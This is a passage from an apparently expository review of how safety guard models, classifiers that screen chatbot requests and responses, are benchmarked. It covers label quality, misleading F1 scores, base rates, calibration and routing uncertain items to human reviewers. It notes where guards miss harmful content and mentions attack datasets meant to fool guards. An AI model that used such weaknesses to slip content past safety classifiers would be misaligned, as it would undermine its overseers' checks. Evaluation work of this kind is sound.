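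A standard also has to remain stable long enough for people to use it. The draft MLCommons standard had a separate category for elections, but version 1.0 moved voting advice into the specialised advice category. The seven-category project left out elections and disinformation because it considered that part of the standard unstable. Two guards described as following MLCommons may therefore differ on whether a false polling date is a violation, so a comparison between them needs to state which version of the standard each one follows.

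## Scores on shared benchmarks with fixed labels

Most published comparisons of guard models use public datasets whose items are already labelled, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". The tester runs each guard on the same items and counts how often its verdicts match the labels. The test takes little effort and is repeatable, so outsiders can use it to check a developer's claims. However, the labels reflect one group's judgement under one set of rules, and they stay the same even when a guard follows a different policy.

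### The common test sets

Seven datasets recur in these comparisons.

| Test set | Size | Content | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (2022) | 1,680 | Short texts | A yes-or-no flag for each category in OpenAI's taxonomy |
| ToxicChat | About 10,000 | Real conversations between users and a chatbot | Agreement of at least three annotators |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 in one widely used version | Questions with chatbot answers | Human annotators, using 14 harm categories |
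| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248, including training data | Prompts and conversations | Human annotators, mostly by majority |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Synthetic requests with responses | Human annotators, with a check by GPT-4 |
| XSTest | 450 | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful counterparts | Set by design |
| HarmBench | 400 | Descriptions of harmful behaviour | All unsafe by design |

ToxicChat is the closest of these to live chatbot traffic. Its labels follow Zampieri and colleagues' 2019 scheme for offensive language, and Inan and colleagues note that the strict voting rule reduces label noise. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) notes that harmful intent in these conversations may be implicit, which makes them harder to judge than a plain insult.

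WildGuardTest is the test set for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. Annotators decided whether each request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. *WildGuard* (2024) reports Fleiss' kappa values of 0.55, 0.72 and 0.50 for their agreement on these three tasks, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then had GPT-4 classify every item and inspected by hand those on which it disagreed with the chosen label. This check can find careless labels, but it misses mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators both made.

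The labels in XSTest and HarmBench did not require a vote. XSTest checks whether guards react to alarming words in harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it cannot measure false alarms. Precision is always 1 if the guard flags anything, and F1 reduces to 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. A guard that misses half the items still gets an F1 of 0.67, and a program that flags everything gets 1.

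### The Nemotron 3.5 scorecard

NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety are unusually informative because they include the general model from which NVIDIA made the guard, Gemma 3-4B. Singh and colleagues report these F1 scores for text and for requests that combine text with an image:

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, requests | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
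| XSTest, requests | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| WildGuardTest, requests | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| VLGuard, image and text | 0.90 | No image input | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MM-SafetyBench, image and text | 0.71 | No image input | 0.61 | 0.60 |

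Qwen3Guard scores highest in every text comparison, averaging 0.89 on requests and 0.86 on responses, compared with 0.85 and 0.83 for Nemotron. Unlike Qwen3Guard, Nemotron also handles images. It averages 0.81 on the two image sets, compared with 0.68 for Gemma 3-4B, and its lead over Llama Guard 4 is larger on VLGuard than on MM-SafetyBench. It is also faster than Llama Guard 4 on images, taking 76 milliseconds per item compared with 118.

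Safety training improved Gemma by about 0.05 on text requests and 0.10 on responses. Even before this training, Gemma beats Llama Guard 4 on Aegis and WildGuardTest requests, which shows that a general model can come quite close to these benchmarks' labels. It doesn't show that Llama Guard 4 is worse at judging harm, because the labels follow different taxonomies from its own.

Nemotron trails Qwen3Guard by only 0.01 on Aegis requests but by 0.05 on the other two request sets, possibly because Nemotron's taxonomy is adapted from the Aegis one. The same pattern appears in the multilingual results. Over eight sets of requests in several languages, Nemotron averages 0.854 and Qwen3Guard 0.853, although Qwen3Guard scores higher on six of the eight. Nemotron matches Qwen3Guard's average mainly because it scores 0.97 on an adapted multilingual version of Aegis, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3Guard.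 Without that set, the averages would be 0.84 for Nemotron and 0.85 for Qwen3Guard.

Nemotron had one good result in the multilingual tests that is hard to attribute to its taxonomy. On LinguaSafe, it scored 0.719 in Vietnamese and 0.722 in Russian, two languages outside its safety training, compared with 0.713 in English. Gemma scored 0.676 and 0.689 in those languages, so much of the ability was probably present before the safety training.

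To measure false alarms, Singh and colleagues ran the guard on three collections of harmless images and questions. It flagged 3% of items in MMMU, a set of university-level problems, and 0.1% in AI2D, a set of school science diagrams. In DocVQA, a set of scanned documents and forms, it flagged 6%, four times the rate of Llama Guard 4. The team suggests that such documents resemble private data. For a company that processes invoices or medical forms, the DocVQA figure is more relevant than the 3% average across the three collections.

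Reasoning before the verdict had mixed effects in tests with supplied policies. It raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a video game company's rules and from 0.86 to 0.89 for tax rules, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film scenario and from 0.91 to 0.86 for general safety rules. Average F1 was 0.85 with or without reasoning, slightly above the 0.83 of Granite Guardian 3.3.

### Fourteen guards on 79,331 samples

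Developers choose which tests to publish, so independent comparisons are a useful check. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on a combined set of English requests from HarmBench, BeaverTails, StrongREJECT and RealToxicityPrompts. They kept eight kinds of harm, including violence, profanity and health misinformation, and dropped items about topics such as cybercrime and privacy.

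The study ranked the guards by recall because missing harmful content was considered worse than flagging safe content. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came first at 84.0%, followed by an older 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard at 77.3% and WildGuard at 73.8%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% of harmful content and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 24.9%. Size had no clear relation to recall, as the correlation was 0.21 and could easily be chance in a sample of 14. The guards also differ in their policies, training data and base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

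These figures are hard to interpret because of where the labels come from. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 67,521 of the 79,331 samples (85%), including every safe one. Its labels come from Perspective API, the older toxicity classifier, and Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if any of seven toxicity scores exceeded 0.5. The test therefore measures agreement with another classifier on these samples.

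The results by category fit this explanation. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent content and 12% of profanity, while EthicalEye, a model with only 270 million parameters, caught 19% of violent content and 92% of profanity. A simple explanation for the missed profanity is that Llama Guard's taxonomy is based on the MLCommons hazards, which have no category for swearing. Harsh and colleagues suspect instead that Llama Guard relies on keywords, but a keyword filter would be good at finding swear words.

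BeaverTails annotators judged each answer together with its question, whereas Harsh and colleagues tested only requests. If the guards were given only the questions, some "unsafe" labels referred to answers that the guards never received.

The ranking also depends on the choice of metric. Qwen3Guard had high recall but wrongly flagged about 46% of the safe samples. The older Nemotron guard had a slightly higher F1, at 0.761 against 0.756. F1 penalizes indiscriminate flagging only lightly when more than half the test items are unsafe. Flagging every sample in this test would have given perfect recall, a precision of 54.7% (the share of unsafe samples) and an F1 of 0.71. Eight of the 14 guards had a lower F1 than that.

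Much of Qwen3Guard's lead comes from Harsh and colleagues counting its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, recall fell from 84.0% to 46.8% and precision rose from 68.8% to 89.1%, which would have placed Qwen3Guard tenth.

Harsh and colleagues also varied the Perspective score above which a text counted as unsafe, which changed the labels but not the guards' verdicts. The table gives F1 for the five guards with the highest recall.

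| Guard | Cut-off 0.3 (90.6% unsafe) | Cut-off 0.5 (54.7% unsafe) | Cut-off 0.7 (24.5% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge 7B | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable. This is true of recall, but the F1 ranking at 0.7 is the exact reverse of the ranking at 0.3. The broader the definition of harm, the more it favours guards that flag freely.

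### Nineteen guards and rules from 150 policies

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from published rules. The team used a program to collect more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, such as finance, law, education and social media. With help from GPT-4o, they extracted over 1,000 rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories. They then prompted language models with weak safety training to write examples that broke a given rule, and generated a safe counterpart to each example on the same topic with the intent reversed. The dataset has over 100,000 items, including single requests, conversations and attacks designed to fool a guard.

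The safe and unsafe versions of each item share a subject, so this design tests more than whether a classifier can spot alarming words. It also covers harms that older sets mostly leave out, such as insider trading and forged legal evidence. Its weakness is that the content is synthetic. Each label is based on what the generating model was asked to write, so the label would be wrong if the model wrote a weak violation or a dubious safe version.

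None of the 19 guards led in every domain. A classifier built on GPT-4o had the highest F1 on social media, at 0.76 to 0.79. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models led in finance (0.90), law (0.80) and education (0.80), while MD-Judge 2 led in cybersecurity (0.89). The best score on code generation was only 0.64. Kang and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian's training favoured formal, business-related content. That would fit IBM's customer base, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

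Newer versions were not always better. The table follows Llama Guard through three generations.

| Domain | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 0.497 | 0.612 | 0.621 |
| Finance | 0.646 | 0.496 | 0.585 |
| Data protection (GDPR) | 0.644 | 0.327 | 0.060 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.880 | 0.816 | 0.835 |

The score on data protection fell from 0.644 to 0.060, probably because the newer guard treats most breaches of data protection rules as outside its policy. The drop is too large to be a gradual loss of skill. The low score is informative even if it does not reflect poor judgement, because the guard would be useless to a company that needs to detect such breaches.

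Low F1 scores can also make a poor classifier look better than a cautious one. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion parameters, had an F1 between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain. Its recall and precision were both close to 50%, about what random guessing would achieve on a balanced set. It still had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 in 6 of the 12 columns of results, because F1 is lower for a guard that rarely flags anything than for one that guesses.

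### Why the rankings disagree

A third study, *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), introduces a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a policy, and compares it with existing guards on eight datasets. The next table shows the average F1 scores from this study beside the results of the other two.

| Guard | Harsh and colleagues | Suleymanov and colleagues, average | Kang and colleagues, lowest to highest domain |
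|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.550–0.865 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.38 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.053–0.835 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0–0.268 |

WildGuard does well in all three studies. The other three guards rank in opposite orders in the first two columns, with gpt-oss-safeguard the worst of the three in one study and the best in the other. Profanity explains part of the reversal, since Harsh and colleagues count it as unsafe and gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 9% of it. But that guard also caught only 37% of the violent content in their data. It applies whatever policy the tester supplies, so its score depends on the policy's wording as well as on the model.

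Studies can also use the same dataset name for different tests. For HarmBench, Harsh and colleagues used harmful requests, and WildGuard caught all of those they kept. Suleymanov and colleagues used 210 chatbot responses to attacks, some of them safe, and WildGuard's F1 was 0.86. Judging whether an attack succeeded is harder than recognising a harmful request. Their samples were also small, with between 50 and 450 items. With 180 items and an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so small differences between guards on a single set could be due to chance.

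ShieldGemma's results vary the most. Suleymanov and colleagues found the 2B version far better than the 9B version, with average F1 scores of 0.42 and 0.15, whereas Kang and colleagues found the 9B version better in every domain. The threshold may be partly responsible. *PAM* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma's F1 on several training sets was highest with thresholds of 0.14 for the 2B model and 0.17 for the 9B model. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would pass many items that it had ranked as relatively risky. Its narrow policy also lowers its scores. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that the guard misses most of the harms in BeaverTails.

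### Misjudgements, bad labels and different rules

A guard may pass an item labelled "unsafe" for at least three reasons: the guard misinterpreted the text, the annotators mislabelled it, or the guard's policy allows the content. A fixed-label test counts all three as the same error.

*Safety-Flag* includes this sentence from a public hate speech dataset: "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Two general models flagged it and a third did not. The sentence contains no slur, so the third model may have failed to recognise the prejudice. But if the model was following a policy that prohibited only slurs, threats and dehumanising language, it was right to pass the sentence. A tester cannot tell which explanation applies without knowing what policy the model was applying.

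Several teams have tried to estimate how many errors come from bad labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) inspected some of its guard's errors on five benchmarks and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Some items were fragments, such as "Like a gun?", that nobody could classify reliably without the rest of the conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard for requests only, concludes that most of the supposedly harmful requests its guard missed were mislabelled.

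These findings are plausible, but the method favours the guard. A developer who reviews only the disagreements can recount some of the guard's errors as correct answers, but will miss cases where the guard and the label are both wrong. The reviewers also judge by their own policy, so a "mislabelled" item may have been labelled correctly under the benchmark's rules. In a fairer check, people who did not know the guard's decisions would relabel the whole test set under one written policy.

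*Protect* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel public safety data, and its developers then audited samples of the proposed changes. The new labels differed from the old ones for 20.9% of 48,218 items in one part of the data and 20.3% of 17,004 in another. The developers attribute much of the difference to keyword-based labels. The changed labels reflect policy changes and mistakes by Gemini as well as corrections, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of the error rate in public labels.

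People who agree on the categories can still disagree about how strictly to apply them. *FlexGuard* (2026) introduces a test with several levels of strictness and finds that guards that do well at one level can do much worse at another. A dataset with a single yes-or-no label per example tests only one level, which is usually unstated.

Companies have had little public data for testing how well a guard would apply their own rules. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, earlier benchmarks had neither human labels made under a particular platform's policy nor the platform's own moderation decisions. GuardSet-X is based on real policies, but its posts are artificial.

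### Material already seen in training

A guard model may also score well on a public test set because the test items were in its training data. More often, the developer trained it on one part of a dataset and tested it on another. Then the model has not seen the test items, but it has learned the style of the prompts, the annotators' habits and where they draw the line between safe and unsafe.

WildGuardTest is a held-out part of the synthetic data that the Allen Institute used to build WildGuard's training set. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that model-written prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which inflates accuracy compared with real traffic. Anyone who trains and tests a guard on such prompts will overestimate how well it handles misspelled or rambling messages.

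The size of this advantage is hard to measure. In the comparison by Suleymanov and colleagues, JailJudge-Finetuned, a guard trained alongside the JailJudge dataset, had an F1 of 0.92 on that dataset, 0.75 on WildGuard data and 0.40 on ToxicChat. The higher score on JailJudge seems to reflect this advantage, but the dataset may also be easier than the others, since a group of prompted gpt-oss-20b models voting on each item also reached 0.92 on it without being trained as a guard.

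*Safety-Flag* addresses the problem by reporting separate results for datasets with no documented overlap with a guard's training data. This helps, but developers do not always disclose their training data, and the web text used to train general models may include public benchmarks. New test sets avoid the problem only until developers train on them.

### When violations are rare

Unsafe items make up 54.7% of the samples used by Harsh and colleagues and 100% of HarmBench, but 3.4% of the random sample of OpenAI's traffic described earlier. A guard with a strong benchmark score could therefore do much worse on live traffic. The smaller guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* averaged an F1 of 0.909 on seven public sets, with a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. If both rates stayed the same on 10,000 live messages, of which 340 were unsafe, the guard would catch about 308 and raise about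 415 false alarms. Its precision would be 43% and its F1 0.58.

A guard may perform better or worse in live use than on a benchmark. It may raise fewer false alarms, because datasets such as XSTest deliberately include safe requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, whereas most live messages are about homework, recipes or code. But live traffic also contains material that no benchmark covers, as Nemotron's results on scanned documents illustrate. Measuring performance in live use requires a large labelled sample of ordinary traffic.

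### How close the public sets are to saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Some results suggest that the public benchmarks are nearly saturated. The larger HaloGuard 1.0 model averages 0.920 on seven of them, and the smaller one, with a fifth of the parameters, averages only 0.011 less. In the study by Harsh and colleagues, the five guards with the highest recall all caught at least 99% of the HarmBench requests. HarmBench is therefore of little use for choosing among good guards, though it can still identify weak ones.

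The claim is much weaker for other material. Qwen3Guard's F1 on WildGuardTest is 0.90 for requests but 0.79 for responses, and 0.79 was the best response score in NVIDIA's comparison. Suleymanov and colleagues tested systems on a sample of ToxicChat, and none exceeded 0.58, including the debating system they had designed. The highest score on image-and-text requests in MM-SafetyBench was 0.71. Scores on these sets could still rise, although better guards may not be able to close the whole gap.

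Errors in the labels limit the score of even a perfect classifier. Suppose a test has 500 items labelled "unsafe" and 500 labelled "safe", and 50 labels in each group are wrong. A classifier that judged every item correctly would flag 450 of the items labelled "unsafe" and 50 of those labelled "safe", so its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.90. A classifier could score higher only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes, which it might learn to do by training on data from the same source.

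A guard model's score of 0.92 on one benchmark may be close to the maximum, while a score of 0.58 on another may mostly reflect a conflict between the guard's rules and the annotators'. ToxicChat is a likely example, because its labels are based on offensive language and many guards check for dangerous requests. A guard with better judgement would score only slightly higher on ToxicChat unless it also used that benchmark's definition of harm.

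## Error direction, confidence and limits on false alarms

Even on a test with perfect labels, F1 hides which kind of error a classifier makes. Written as counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe items the classifier flags, FP the number of safe items it flags, and FN the number of unsafe items it misses. False alarms and misses enter the formula only as a sum. Suppose that a test has 100 unsafe and 100 safe requests. Classifier A catches 90 of the unsafe requests and flags 50 safe ones, while classifier B catches 63 and flags 5. Both have an F1 of 0.75, but A would block half of all harmless requests and B would let through more than a third of the harmful ones.

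### The same items for every model

*Safety-Flag*, a benchmark by Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology, reports false alarms and missed harmful items separately. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, about half of them harmful, and gave every model the same items. The datasets are BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen (implicit hostility towards groups), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue; unrelated to ToxicChat) and Ethics (whether an everyday action is immoral). Each item keeps its original label, so what counts as harmful still varies between datasets.

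The general models had to choose between A ("flag") and B ("do not flag"). In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. Hu ran the last three models for reference only.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.863 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.793 |
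| Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.443 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.853 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.057 | 0.249 | 0.843 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.165 | 0.208 | 0.813 |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1 mini had similar macro-F1 scores, but Gemma flagged more than a quarter of harmless items and GPT-4.1 mini missed a quarter of harmful ones. Further training can change this balance. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers, had a false-alarm rate one-fifth of the original's.

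The prompt accounts for part of the extreme results. Hu tested four of the models on three datasets with a reworded instruction, and again with the letters swapped so that B meant "flag". Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49% with the new wording and to 33% with the swapped letters. On Ethics, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80% of immoral actions to flagging 73% of acceptable ones with the letters swapped. The 85% figure therefore fairly describes Llama-3.1-8B with one prompt, but it is weak evidence about how well the model recognises harm.

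Hu compared the six main general models with four guards, leaving out Ethics because guards are not designed to judge everyday morality.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General models, mean of six | 0.329 | 0.182 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 |

All four guard models raise fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma miss far more harmful content. WildGuard and Aegis make fewer errors of both kinds than the general average, although each was trained on data that overlaps with the test source of the same name.

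The average for the general models is also a weak standard, because Llama-3.1-8B raises it. Without that model, the mean false-alarm rate would be about 0.23. Over the same six datasets, Qwen2.5-32B has a false-alarm rate of about 0.20 and a miss rate of about 0.09, which is close to WildGuard's performance, though Qwen is more than four times as large. The comparison covers older models and omits Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Some of the guards' misses are also items that their own policies allow. The results are good evidence that these guards lean towards letting content through, but they don't show that specialised training causes misses.

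### False alarms when violations are rare

Precision falls when violations are rare, and how far it falls depends mainly on the false-positive rate. If π is the share of items that are unsafe, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives 10,000 items, of which 300 are unsafe, and its classifier catches 80% of the unsafe ones. The table shows the result at two false-positive rates.

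| | 5% of safe items flagged | 0.5% of safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 240 | 240 |
| False flags | 485 | About 49 |
| Total to review | 725 | About 289 |
| Precision | 33% | 83% |

At the 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would see two harmless items for every violation. Catching all 300 unsafe items at that rate would raise precision only to 38%, so the false-positive rate matters much more than recall for this service. Ovalle and colleagues used a 5% limit to compare Iris Content Guard with other models. That is a reasonable basis for comparison, but the limit may be too loose for a service with few violations.

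Some violations are far rarer than 3%. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and an estimated 0.29% were hateful. At that base rate, even the stricter classifier in the table would have a precision of about 32%.

Their tests of real classifiers gave worse results. No threshold achieved both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, and GPT-5.1, given a definition of hate speech, reached high recall only with very low precision. Crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score, and other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. Apart from GPT-5.1, the systems were Perspective API and older open classifiers, so a current guard model might do better.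 But the annotators themselves agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa was 0.50), which limits how much any classifier could improve.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

An operator who wants to set a threshold, or to decide which items people should check, needs to know how far to trust the model's scores. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into M bins by confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen label, and computes

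ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc_m is the share of those verdicts that are correct, conf_m is their average confidence, and N is the total number of verdicts. If a bin's average confidence is 0.95 but only 80% of its verdicts are correct, its gap is 0.15.

Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guards and found that most verdicts from Llama Guard and WildGuard had confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy) on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard 3's ECE on requests ranged from 7.6% to 33.4% depending on the dataset. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an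 F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

The standard correction is temperature scaling. The developer divides the difference between the two answer logits by a constant T, fitted on labelled examples:

s_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no) / T))

If the "yes" logit is 4 higher than the "no" logit, the uncorrected score is 0.98, and T = 4 lowers it to 0.73. A value of T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5 but keeps the items in the same order and doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Verdicts at other fixed thresholds can change. For example, an operator who flags everything above 0.9 would stop flagging this item.

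All six general models in *Safety-Flag* needed a temperature (T) above 1, from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6, with Gemma-2-9B's ECE falling from 0.169 to 0.037. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards trained to give stable verdicts when a text is reworded were about as well calibrated as guards corrected by temperature scaling.

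However, a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee accurate classification. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it missed more than half of the harmful items. An average can also hide misplaced confidence on one type of item. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it classified nearly every item as harmful with high confidence.

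A temperature fitted on one dataset also works poorly on another, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out. One reason is that base rates differ. Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe, so an item with that score has 4 to 1 odds of being unsafe. If only 3% of live items are unsafe, and the score distributions for safe and unsafe items stay the same, the odds fall to 4 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.12 to 1, which is an 11% chance of being unsafe. An operator who wants to use scores as probabilities therefore has to calibrate on live traffic or correct for the difference in base rates.

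### One sentence, seven scores

Scores from different systems are not comparable. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, built by inserting the names of 125 groups into fixed phrases. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Fasching and Lelkes also compared scores with verdicts and inferred that Mistral's service flagged content above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. An operator who switched services but kept the old threshold would unintentionally change which content gets flagged.

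The systems also treated groups differently. For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, even when they gave it a low score. Since the phrases were the same for every group, a single threshold would protect some groups more than others.

Much of this disagreement concerns policy. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech, to see which definition each model would use. They counted high scores on positive sentences as false alarms. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, compared with 0.03 for OpenAI's. But under the definition that Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, support for hateful entities is hate speech, so Mistral's high score could be correct. Fasching and Lelkes's study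 is strong evidence that the choice of system changes the outcome, but it can't show which system makes the fewest errors.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Abstention means that the classifier decides only the items on which it is confident and passes the rest to a person. The tester sorts the N verdicts from most to least confident and keeps the first k. Coverage is the share the machine still decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts:

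coverage = k / N

selective risk = (number of wrong verdicts among the first k) / k

Abstention helps only if the wrong verdicts come late in the order. The table gives Hu's results for four models.

| Model | Error rate, all items | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
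| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Passing a fifth of the items to human reviewers nearly halves Qwen's error rate but barely helps OLMo, which is often wrong when it is confident. Temperature scaling cannot improve these results, because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence. Hu also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The stated values were better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, but worse at ranking errors below correct answers. The better signal therefore depends on whether the operator needs a probability or a ranking.

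How much to pass on is a question of cost. If q is the probability that a verdict is correct, and reviewers are always right, review is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to estimate q from a language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and two extra answers it could give: that the evidence was inconclusive, or that the policy's definition was inconclusive. These answers also help with routing cases, because an experienced reviewer can settle a case with unclear evidence, but a gap in the policy requires a new rule.

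For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's moderation dataset, trusting every verdict cost an estimated $127. The best simple rule based on token probabilities sent 331 items to human reviewers and cost $132, more than using no review. The trained model sent 148 and cost $38. These savings depend on assuming that a review costs 64% as much as an error, which seems high for serious harms, and on a test set in which about one verdict in six was wrong. Savings were smaller on a set of short videos, and some open models showed none. Asking the models to reason step by step made their confidence less reliable, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out of their main comparison.

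When violations are rare, reviewers can start with the items most likely to be violations. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested could not separate hateful tweets from the rest, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. That top 3.2% still contained roughly 20 harmless tweets for each hateful one, so the team simulated a queue that also prioritized tweets already attracting replies and shares. For English tweets, preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, even with three reviewers per tweet.

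### Predicting when a guard is wrong

Some operators have promised customers that no person will read their data, so they can neither review uncertain items nor measure their guard's accuracy on live traffic. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, propose a second model that estimates whether each verdict is right. For a text x with true label y and a guard's verdict ŷ, it estimates

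c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ)

The Microsoft team tested the idea on Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with 13 datasets. They held out each dataset in turn and built the second model from the other 12, to simulate unfamiliar traffic. On these datasets, the guards' false-positive rates averaged 6% to 10%, but they missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged.

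GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt gave the best results. It correctly classified 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts as right or wrong, compared with 58% for a program that marked every verdict as right. The figures were 79% and 68% for Qwen3Guard, and 83% and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

These gains are less surprising given that GPT-5.4 was in effect classifying the text a second time. With only two possible verdicts, judging whether "safe" is wrong is the same as judging whether the text is unsafe. Most of the datasets also contain attacks on AI systems, such as commands hidden in documents, which a content-safety policy may not cover. Some of the errors may therefore be consistent gaps in the guards' policies, which a second model could learn to spot from suitable examples.

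Smaller models, fine-tuned for the task or trained on numerical representations of the text, were cheaper but less accurate. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.206, but were still useful for ranking verdicts. An operator who tolerated a 10% error rate could use the best of these models to accept 24% to 36% of the guards' verdicts, and would have to send the rest to a stronger model. Faulkner and colleagues set the cut-offs for accepting verdicts using labelled test data. An operator who cannot label live traffic could not directly check whether the error rate was still 10%.

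### Whether recall should come first

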